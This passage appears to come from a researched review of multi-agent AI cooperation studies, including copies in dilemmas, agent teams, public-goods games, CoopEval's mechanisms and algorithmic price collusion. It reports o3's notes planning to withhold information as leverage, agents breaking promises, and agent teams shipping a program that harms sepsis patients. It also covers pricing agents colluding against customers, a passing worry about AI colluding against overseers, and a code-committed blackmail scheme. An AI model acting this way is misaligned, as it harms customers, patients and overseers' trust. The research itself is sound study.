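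Even simple programs can be hard to predict, though. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found pairs of programs that look certain to defect against each other but cooperate, and pairs that look certain to cooperate but defect. Language models are even harder to predict because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. A program could check that two models are identical, but it could not work out from the numbers what a different model would do. Each side would also need assurance that the code it is shown is the code the other side is running.

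### Copies in a one-shot dilemma

A machine may have a reason to cooperate with its own copy even if neither can inspect the other. As shown in the third section, cooperating in the restaurant example has the higher expected value when the chance that both make the same choice is above 5/7. For two exact copies with the same input and no randomness, that chance is 100 per cent. They get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they don't, and neither can exploit the other.

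Under evidential decision theory, this is a reason to cooperate, because cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Under causal decision theory it is not, because only an action's effects count and neither choice causes the other. Opponents of causal decision theory reply that defecting pays more only if one agent defects while its copy cooperates, which both sides agree is impossible. The two sides disagree about what a choice is for, so more facts about the machines wouldn't settle the dispute.

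The dispute matters less to a developer who supplies both assistants. Installing a cooperative program in both causes both to cooperate, so the developer's best choice is the same under either theory. The dispute matters again once the assistants are running and each has to decide for its own client.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) observes that philosophers and economists could treat this as a curiosity when the players were people, because no two people reason identically. AI agents, however, may run on the same model. Exact copies are still rare, because the model, the surrounding software and the instructions must all match, and two assistants with different clients have different instructions.

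Kundu and colleagues extend the analysis to near-copies by letting b stand for the chance that if one player switched strategy, the other would make the same switch. With the restaurant payoffs, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects a payoff of b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5. Cooperation is stable when b is at least 1/2, because this payoff is then no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. When b is 0, the players decide independently and the model gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, they choose the strategy that is best for both if both use it.

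### Cooperation by similarity score

Kundu and colleagues then tested how nine language models respond to such information. They told each model that it was playing a single prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent, and sampled ten decisions at each score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100.

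The other three didn't follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often with the causal argument that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, but it never cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-4o was inconsistent throughout.

The models' written reasoning doesn't support the idea of loyalty to one's own kind that the paper's title suggests. In most cases the stated goal was to maximise the model's own payoff, and the welfare of both players was rarely mentioned. As the score rose, the reasoning more often included the argument that similar agents would reach the same decision.

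That argument depends on what the score measures. Suppose it is the chance X that the other agent makes the same choice. If an agent that doesn't match always defects, cooperating is worth 3X with the restaurant payoffs and defecting is worth 1, so a score above 33 per cent is enough. If an agent that doesn't match makes the opposite choice, the threshold is again 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Most models that did this calculation made the first assumption, and a few made the second.

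The source of the score made little difference to many models. Kundu and colleagues told five models that it came from one of ten sources, such as moral dilemmas, personality tests, or sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated readily even when the score was based on random sequences. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that such scores were meaningless, but still cooperated in about 25 and 67 per cent of cases, respectively, when the score was 100. People have a similar weakness and are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

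The models were also poor judges of similarity. Their answers to a set of very hard exam questions differed so much that they defected almost every time when the similarity scores were based on agreement. When they read each other's answers and explanations and assigned the scores themselves, they rated one another as highly similar and cooperated far more often. Similarity scores worked about as well as contracts at best and less well than reputation at worst, depending on how the researchers calculated them. Two agents earn more when both cooperate, whatever their reason, but anyone who can forge the score can cheat an agent that cooperates because of an arbitrary number and collect the payoff of 5.

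These were mostly small, cheap models, and Kundu and colleagues expect that later ones may examine such scores more critically. More capable models may also be more likely to cooperate with their copies. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

### Differences of degree and new routes

Machine partners differ from human ones largely in degree. People also have conventions that strangers don't share, such as which side of the road to drive on, and they treat outsiders worse than their own group. They may treat machines worse for a different reason. Karpus and colleagues note that people usually cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them, whereas the players in their study expected as much from an AI as from a person. How much less people cooperate with machines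 varies with the country, the game and whether the partners can talk.

Programs also differ from people in speed, and this difference is large but still one of degree. Two programs can respond to a defection within milliseconds, which leaves a cheat little time to profit. The same speed means they can retaliate against each other many times before any person notices.

Human institutions can be transparent to each other, though less so than programs. Critch and colleagues point out that one company can read another's bylaws, much as one program can read another's code. But bylaws only constrain what employees may do, while code determines what a program does, provided it is the code that actually runs. Being able to read each other's code and to be copied exactly gives machines a way to cooperate that people lack. Two strangers who will never meet again can't show each other the reasoning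 that will produce their decisions, and neither can be sure that the other thinks exactly as they do.

People can still use this approach by delegating to programs, as the two restaurant clients did. A person and a program can't use it together, because the person has no code to show. A program that cooperates only with its copies would respond to a customer who books by phone as it would to a program with different code, by reserving several tables.

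## Inability, unwillingness and bad incentives: experiments with AI agents

When two booking assistants both hoard restaurant tables, the result alone doesn't show why. They may have been unable to cooperate, for instance because one never read the other's offer. They may have been unwilling, because they learned in training to treat other assistants as rivals. Or they may have had no reason to cooperate, because hoarding served their clients best.

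Each cause needs a different remedy. Agents that are unable to cooperate need better skills, clearer procedures or a way to communicate. Unwilling agents need different training or replacing with a different model. If the incentives are bad, whoever runs the setting can add a mechanism, such as contracts or a reputation system, that makes cooperating in each agent's interest without changing anyone's goals.

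Experimenters can isolate one cause of failed cooperation by removing the others. If the agents share a goal and lose nothing by helping, bad incentives can't explain a failure. If one agent can do the whole job alone, a lack of technical skill can't explain why two agents fail at it. Few experiments remove the other causes completely.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

The clash of driving rules that Hammond and colleagues produced, described in the first section, is a clear case of inability, because both models had the goal of clearing a path for the emergency vehicle. Those models are now very old, and current models should solve this problem easily if they can exchange messages beforehand.

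Newer models still fail when the clash is harder to spot. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 155 programming tasks for pairs of agents that serve different developers but work on the same software. In a simplified example, one developer wants a sorting command to ignore capitalization, and the other wants it to have an option for descending order. Each agent can rewrite the command to suit its own developer, but the two versions conflict when combined, even though a single command could do both.

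In 85 of the tasks, the two requests call for different changes to the same code, like this. In the other 70, the two agents' work must fit together, as when one agent writes a function that supplies data and the other writes code that uses it. The researchers checked that, for every task, a single program could satisfy both requests. They also gave both requests to a single agent to measure how much of the difficulty was technical. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the final code satisfied both requests.

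| Model and type of task | One agent with both requests | Two agents, unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: clashing requests | 62 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8: work that must fit together | 86 | 57 |
| Three open-weight models: clashing requests | 60 | 19 |
| Three open-weight models: work that must fit together | 72 | 53 |

Telling each agent that the other existed made no significant difference. Letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and raised the cost. The agents generally wrote about the right things, but they often read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. When they took turns instead of working at the same time, they succeeded in about half the tasks. Taking turns wouldn't work for large groups, because each of a hundred agents would have to wait for the other 99.

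Incentives may have played a small part. When requests clashed, one developer usually still got the requested feature in the combined program. But an agent had a reason to coordinate unless it could be sure that its own version would survive.

*CooperBench*, mentioned in the third section, found a similar gap ten months earlier with older models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 25 per cent of its tasks in pairs, about half their success rate when one agent did both parts. Messages between the agents reduced clashing edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents left direct questions unanswered, made claims about their code that their partners couldn't check, and broke explicit promises. They gained nothing by breaking these promises, so they probably lost track of what they had agreed rather than acting in bad faith.

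### Problems that nobody owns

A group can also fail because each member assumes a problem is someone else's to solve. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who don't help in an emergency. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of AI agents sometimes behaved worse than a single agent running on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why.

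In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27. Even if the program treated only those 27 and discharged the other 73, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

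Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Catching fewer cases had some benefit, since a program that treats fewer patients costs less, but the same model had chosen a much safer balance when working alone.

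The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused much of the gap, but the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements even though it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

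Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. In the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by 32 points. The two measures seem to work differently. The safety lead made agents more likely to test and fix the program, while the written requirements made them more cautious in writing their own parts.

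Diffusion of responsibility is partly inability and partly unwillingness. An agent that works on one part of a program may never see the whole program fail. Another may see the failure and leave it alone because the fault is outside its assigned task. Developers train agents to keep to their instructions, and an agent that changed other agents' work whenever it saw fit could also be dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other developers' models may divide responsibility differently.

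### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the usual reasons for agents not to help each other. Ten copies of a model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. Over 20 rounds, the agents could ask for pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks. Sending a copy cost nothing. Each agent earned revenue only from its own tasks, but all were told to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

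The best policy was to ask for whatever was missing, send whatever others asked for, and submit tasks when complete. A simple program that did this finished 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 finished 34, which is 17 per cent of that total, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Across all eight models, general ability was almost unrelated to success, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

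To find out whether the models were unable or unwilling, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. If software sends all the requests, the model only has to answer them, so a low score suggests unwillingness. If software answers all the requests, the model only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks, so a low score suggests inability. The table gives scores for six of the models as a percentage of the best possible result.

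| Model | No automation | Software sends requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it, while o3 didn't share even though it could do the work. About 39 per cent of o3's private reasoning notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for.

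o3-mini's low score could equally reflect inability, although Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that withhold information. It answered 95 per cent of requests when nothing was automated, so it can't have been generally unwilling to share. When requests were automated, the software asked every known holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have coped badly with so many requests.

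They then tried three remedies. One spelled out the best policy in the instructions, another paid an agent $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece of information it shared, and the third hid information such as the other agents' revenues, in case comparisons were making the agents compete. Payment raised o3's output from 17 to 49 per cent of the best possible result, while the clearer instructions raised it to 31 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose problem was inability, instructions helped about twice as much as payment. GPT-5-mini mainly withheld information, but it also gained more from instructions than from payment. Instructions doubled its output, so some of its apparent unwillingness may have been uncertainty about what "cooperate" required. The success of payment also shows that a designer can sometimes make up for a poor disposition by changing the incentives. Hiding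 information more than doubled the output of GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest performer, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent, perhaps because that model had used the public information to coordinate.

### Do models that reason cooperate less?

Two studies from 2025 suggested that training models to reason at length makes them more selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game with four players. Each player either keeps its money or puts it into a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. A player gets back only half of what it contributes, but all four double their money if everyone contributes. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

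| Model without extended reasoning | Contributed | Related model with reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23 | DeepSeek R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93 |

The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, but GPT-4o's own contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent when Li and Shirado had it work through 15 steps before deciding. GPT-4o wrote these steps itself. In one five-step example, the last step was to ensure its self-interest, so the procedure may have encouraged selfishness as well as careful thought.

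In repeated games, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o then gradually contributed less, which lowered the whole group's earnings.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents punish free-riders. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. They then decided how much to contribute to their group's pot. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to take three from another agent or to give another agent one. The researchers didn't tell the models what to aim for.

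Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment, while o1-mini contributed 5.4. In 69 per cent of cases, o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer, while the four models without reasoning never contributed that little. But more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation, since o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens when the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to high.

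These games show how a model weighs its own gain against the group's. They isolate unwillingness less well than experiments in which a model gives up nothing by helping, because a player who cares only about its own money has a reason to keep it. A later study, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that reasoning is the cause. It found that newer models nearly always defect in such games when they play only once, whether or not they reason first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The newer models' behavior doesn't match the October survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest.

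Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. The researchers also told every model to maximise its own points, which may matter because a model that defected was following instructions. *CoopEval* is therefore a poor test of whether models are disposed to cooperate, but a good test of how incentives affect their behaviour.

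### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* changes only the mechanism between experiments, with the same models and games throughout. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They played every possible match in a prisoner's dilemma, a small traveller's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

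With repetition, the same players meet again and can respond to what happened before. The experiment set the chance of another round at 80 per cent and showed players the last three rounds. With reputation, players get a new partner each round and see a record of that partner's past behaviour. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved towards others.

Mediation lets a player have a third party choose for it, under rules that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the two restaurant assistants can delegate to a mediator. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, and each gets 3. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that one, and the assistant that refused gets at most 1. An assistant never does worse by delegating than by defecting, because it gets more if the other assistant delegates and the same if the other refuses.

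Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose an assistant that hoards tables must pay 3 to the other assistant. If the other assistant cooperates, hoarding earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. If the other assistant hoards, cooperating earns 0 + 3 = 3, while hoarding earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other assistant does. In *CoopEval*, the models proposed the contracts and mediators, then voted on which to use.

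Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players. If a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, any of the mechanisms lets the players achieve the preferred outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't want to carry out. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round, and the reputation result applies to the fuller version of that mechanism.

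In the proof, everyone follows *a* until someone deviates, and then everyone switches to *s\**. This threat deters deviation because *s\** is worse for every player than *a*, and it is credible because *s\** is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by refusing to take part. For players that see only the last few rounds, as in the experiment, the researchers prove a weaker version that doesn't require every threat to be credible.

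Under the theorem, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism. The table shows the models' payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal numbers of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | – |
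| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation of what happens if users keep switching to the models that earn most. It starts with equal numbers of each model, and in each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average become more common. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o dies out because the others exploit its occasional cooperation. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that cooperate reliably earn more from each other than poor cooperators do, so they take over. No model learns, so the scores rise only because the mix of models changes, which is roughly what might happen in a market where customers can easily switch. The researchers couldn't run the simulation for reputation, because partners change every round.

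### Why reputation did so badly

All the mechanisms make cooperation a sensible choice for a selfish player, so the differences between their scores must have another cause. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms are easier for models to understand. A contract states the new incentives outright, and with a mediator, a model only has to choose whether to delegate. With reputation, a model has to interpret a partner's history, predict what the partner will do and work out how future partners will react.

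The models' behaviour fits this explanation. They cooperated less when given more history, and less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. A higher chance of another round should strengthen reputation, but it was associated with lower scores. Without a mechanism, even a perfectly skilled selfish player would defect, so the models' inability became visible here only when the incentives favoured cooperation. Expectations may also have mattered, since a model that expects everyone to defect is right to defect too, however well it understands the rules.

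Contracts produced the highest average score, but the models didn't benefit equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, while GPT-4o averaged 0.450. A score above 1 is possible because contracts move money between players. The experiment assumes that contracts enforce themselves at no cost and that nobody disputes what a player did.

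Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to the versions of the mechanisms tested. Reputation might do better if the agents could first agree on what counts as good behaviour, and contracts might do worse if the agents couldn't vote on them. The researchers ran each match-up only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

### From GovSim to agents that write laws

Games about shared resources can involve inability, unwillingness and bad incentives at once. The best-known one for language models is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. As *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules, a lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and in each of 12 rounds every agent decides how many to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. If five agents catch 10 each from a full lake, the remaining 50 fish grow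 back to 100. If they catch 15 each, the remaining 25 grow back to only 50, and the same catch in the next round would empty the lake.

Hammond and colleagues report that the best of the 15 models tested in 2024 sustained the shared resource in only 54 per cent of runs. Each agent had an incentive to take more than its share, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of fishing.

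Later versions change the institutions around the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything the others leave. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) has the agents elect leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets five agents write binding laws as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, move money between agents or expel a member. Software tests each proposal, the agents vote, and the laws that pass take effect automatically.

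When fish were plentiful, law-making raised the share of runs in which the community survived without anyone starving from 52.5 per cent (21 of 40) to 75 per cent (30 of 40). After correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made, the difference is no longer statistically significant. When fish were scarce, laws hardly helped. The lake could then supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents that each needed 7, and the agents were rarely willing to expel anyone. Laws to expel a named member made up 17 per cent of proposals, but fewer than 2 per cent of these expulsion laws passed.

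Letting the models reason at length raised survival under scarcity from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Starting with 100 units in a common fund had the same effect. But every community that survived with reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the eleven that survived with the fund kept all five. Reasoning can therefore both help and harm cooperation, because it can help agents foresee a collapse but also makes them quicker to notice that they can gain by free-riding.

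### Do simple games predict how agents will work?

Small changes in wording can alter a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which the story around a game dramatically changed how a model played it. In Rehm's study, the same expulsion law won approval 8 per cent of the time when the voters saw who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. Adding one sentence could raise the share of agents that approved their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. A cooperation rate from one version of a game is therefore weak evidence about how agents would behave in another version, and even weaker evidence about how they would behave in an office.

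Models' training data also includes writing about famous games. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that this is partly because the game appears so often in training data. Li and Shirado avoided telling their agents that a game would repeat, partly because the models might have learned from published research that cooperation pays in repeated games.

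Agents given a payoff table also know from the start that another party is involved, what each can do and what will follow. In Mediratta and colleagues' tasks, the agents first had to discover that another agent was changing the same code. Many of the agents sharing a computing budget, described in the fifth section, never acted at all. Agents can fail at this stage whatever their disposition, and researchers can't detect this failure with a game that starts with a payoff table.

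Results on one realistic task don't always predict results on another either. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task but the smallest in the news task, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company that tested its agents on one of these tasks would have learned little about how they would do on the other.

The games are more useful for identifying causes, because researchers can change one thing at a time, such as automating requests or adding contracts, and see whether it makes a difference. The realistic studies suggest that inability is the more common problem at work, but most of their tasks gave the agents a common goal or requests that one program could satisfy, so these studies can't show how agents would behave if their owners were competing for the same customers.

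An experiment could combine the two approaches by letting Mediratta and colleagues' agents offer each other payment for a combined program that passes both developers' tests. If the success rate stayed near 16 per cent even when the agents signed such contracts, incentives would not be the main obstacle. If it rose towards the 62 per cent that a single agent achieves, mechanisms that work in simple games would have worked on a much harder task.

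## Cooperation that harms others

Repetition, reputation and contracts help AI agents cooperate, whatever their goal. They can help rival sellers keep prices high just as well as they help two booking assistants stop hoarding tables. Each seller could win customers by undercutting the other, but both earn less if both do it. If neither does, they improve their joint welfare, but their customers pay higher prices.

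The simulated market for pricing programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) can be used to measure this harm. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about 1.47. When the programs settled on a single shared price, it was most often 1.78. The table applies the market's demand formula to both prices, for 100 potential customers. The customers' benefit is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay.

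| Price | Profit of both firms | Customers' benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.78 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 108.6 |

At the higher price, the firms gain 20 and the customers lose 27.5, a net loss of 7.5, because 83 people buy instead of 94. This is successful cooperation only if the customers' welfare doesn't count. Dafoe and colleagues mention other cases of this kind, such as students who share answers in an exam, but their definition of cooperation doesn't settle whose welfare to include.

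### How pricing programs learn to collude

The programs used Q-learning, an older method in which software learns by trial and error what pays best in each situation. Each program sees the prices that both firms charged in the last round and picks one of 15 prices for the next. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of last prices, so the program keeps a table with 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the present and future profit from charging price a after the pair of prices s. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

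new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is over the prices a′ it could charge next. The number α is the weight on new experience, and δ, usually 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The last term lets the program learn that a price cut today brings lower profits tomorrow. The program chooses prices almost at random at first and experiments less over time.

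Nobody programmed them to collude, and they had no prior information about the market and no way to communicate. Yet pairs of the programs earned between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over ordinary competition. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

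High prices alone don't prove collusion. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2011 case in which two simple pricing bots on Amazon raised their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million, which helped neither seller. Calvano and colleagues therefore use "collusion" only where sellers reward high prices and punish low ones. To test for this, they forced one pricing program to cut its price for one round.

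Suppose both programs charge 1.78 and one is forced to cut its price to 1.58. By the demand formula, its profit rises from 32.3 to 35.5 in that round. In the next round, both programs charge about 1.55, and the one that cut its price earns only about 25. Prices then climb back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. Programs that cut their price like this ended up worse off more than 95 per cent of the time. Programs without a memory, which can't punish a price cut, earned little extra profit, and so did programs that gave little weight to future profits.

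The punishment is milder than the permanent retaliation in the repeated restaurant game. Programs that are still experimenting will sometimes cut prices by accident, and permanent retaliation would then keep both at low prices. Each program follows its own table, and together the two tables have the same effect as an agreement, though nobody made one.

The programs learned slowly, however. With typical settings, their behavior took about 850,000 rounds to stabilize, or roughly 19 months if they set one price a minute, although prices began to rise much earlier.

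German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad and colleagues found in a 2020 working paper, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent in markets with competing stations and by 28 per cent where there were only two. A 28 per cent rise would turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 10. Hammond and colleagues say that the results strongly suggest collusion. The larger effect with two stations is consistent with that, but researchers can't tell from margins whether the software punished price cuts, and nobody could force a station to cut its price and watch how its rival responded.

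### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of each firm in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each model saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion, retaliation or that the competitor was also a machine.

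The researchers compared two sets of instructions, and prices rose well above the competitive level under both. One set included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. With the other, which included an instruction to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, profits came close to those of a monopoly. A shopkeeper could easily write either set without thinking about collusion.

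The models' notes help to explain the prices. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set prices again. It charged more, by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's mark-up. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The researchers also erased the model's other notes, so the replacement wasn't the only change, but the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects, which suggests that their content mattered.

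The evidence that the models punished price cuts is weaker. Under the instructions that produced the higher prices, a seller lowered its price by about 1 cent after its rival had charged 10 cents less. That is consistent with mild punishment, but ordinary competitors also follow each other's prices down.

These experiments began with a model that is now very old, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results hold for GPT-5.2. It also cites a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which language models that could communicate used the opportunity to collude.

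Sellers can collude without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided up the markets for several products, again without communicating. It also describes work by Affonso (2026) in which online platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. Having their own agents may therefore not be enough to protect customers.

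Most such studies use identical or nearly identical agents, which may exaggerate the problem. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in patience undermine collusion, because an agent that cares less about future profit has more to gain from undercutting. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the firms used different pricing agents, so some differences seem to matter more than others. Real sellers may also be fairly alike, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). However, sellers who use the same model can still give it different instructions.

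### What competition authorities can do

Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between rivals, but independent programs can learn to keep prices high without making one. Their owners may not know this is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it wouldn't.

Authorities have made more progress where rivals share the same software. The journalist 何 (2026) reported in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* that on 29 July 2026 a US federal appeals court allowed a price-fixing case to proceed against Atlantic City casino hotels and their software supplier, Cendyn. The guests who sued say the hotels fed private data on prices and occupancy into a program called Rainmaker and followed its recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. The court found the claims plausible but has not found the hotels liable. It reasoned that if a person is not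 allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing strategy and tell each one what to charge, an algorithm might not be allowed to either.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the programs in the simulated market, which shared no private data and had no common adviser. European guidelines of September 2026 may go a little further. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an AI-assisted article, reports that shared pricing algorithms can support a finding that several firms hold a dominant position together. But the guidelines address dominant firms that shut out rivals, so they may not help customers who are simply paying too much.

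Daniel Glad, a senior US Justice Department official, has warned companies that they can't avoid responsibility by blaming their software, saying "'The model did it' is not compliance." This pressures firms to understand their pricing tools, but it doesn't make high prices illegal without an agreement.

The same worry extends beyond markets, since AI systems might also collude against the people or other AI systems that oversee them.

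### Coercion uses the same skills

Dafoe and colleagues find that all the main skills of cooperation can also be used against others. For example, understanding what the other side wants can help a negotiator propose a deal that suits both, but it can also help a manipulator work out what the other side fears. Similarly, an agent that can send believable messages and recognise lies is better equipped for both honest dealing and fraud.

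Commitment is the clearest case. In the third section's example of extortion, publishing the client's private messages would leave the blackmailer 5 worse off, so the client might not believe the threat. The threat becomes believable if the blackmailer hands the messages to a program that will publish them unless a payment of 10 arrives, and the client can check the program's code. The client also needs to know that the messages won't be published after the payment, and the same program can guarantee this by deleting the only copy. The extortion works because the blackmailer can make both a credible threat and a credible promise.

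Taking away the power to commit would also weaken the victims. A client who could visibly commit never to pay would give a blackmailer little reason to make the threat. Hammond and colleagues compare this commitment to refusing to negotiate with terrorists. They also warn that AI could make coercion easier and more widespread if it improves surveillance and hacking faster than it improves defences.

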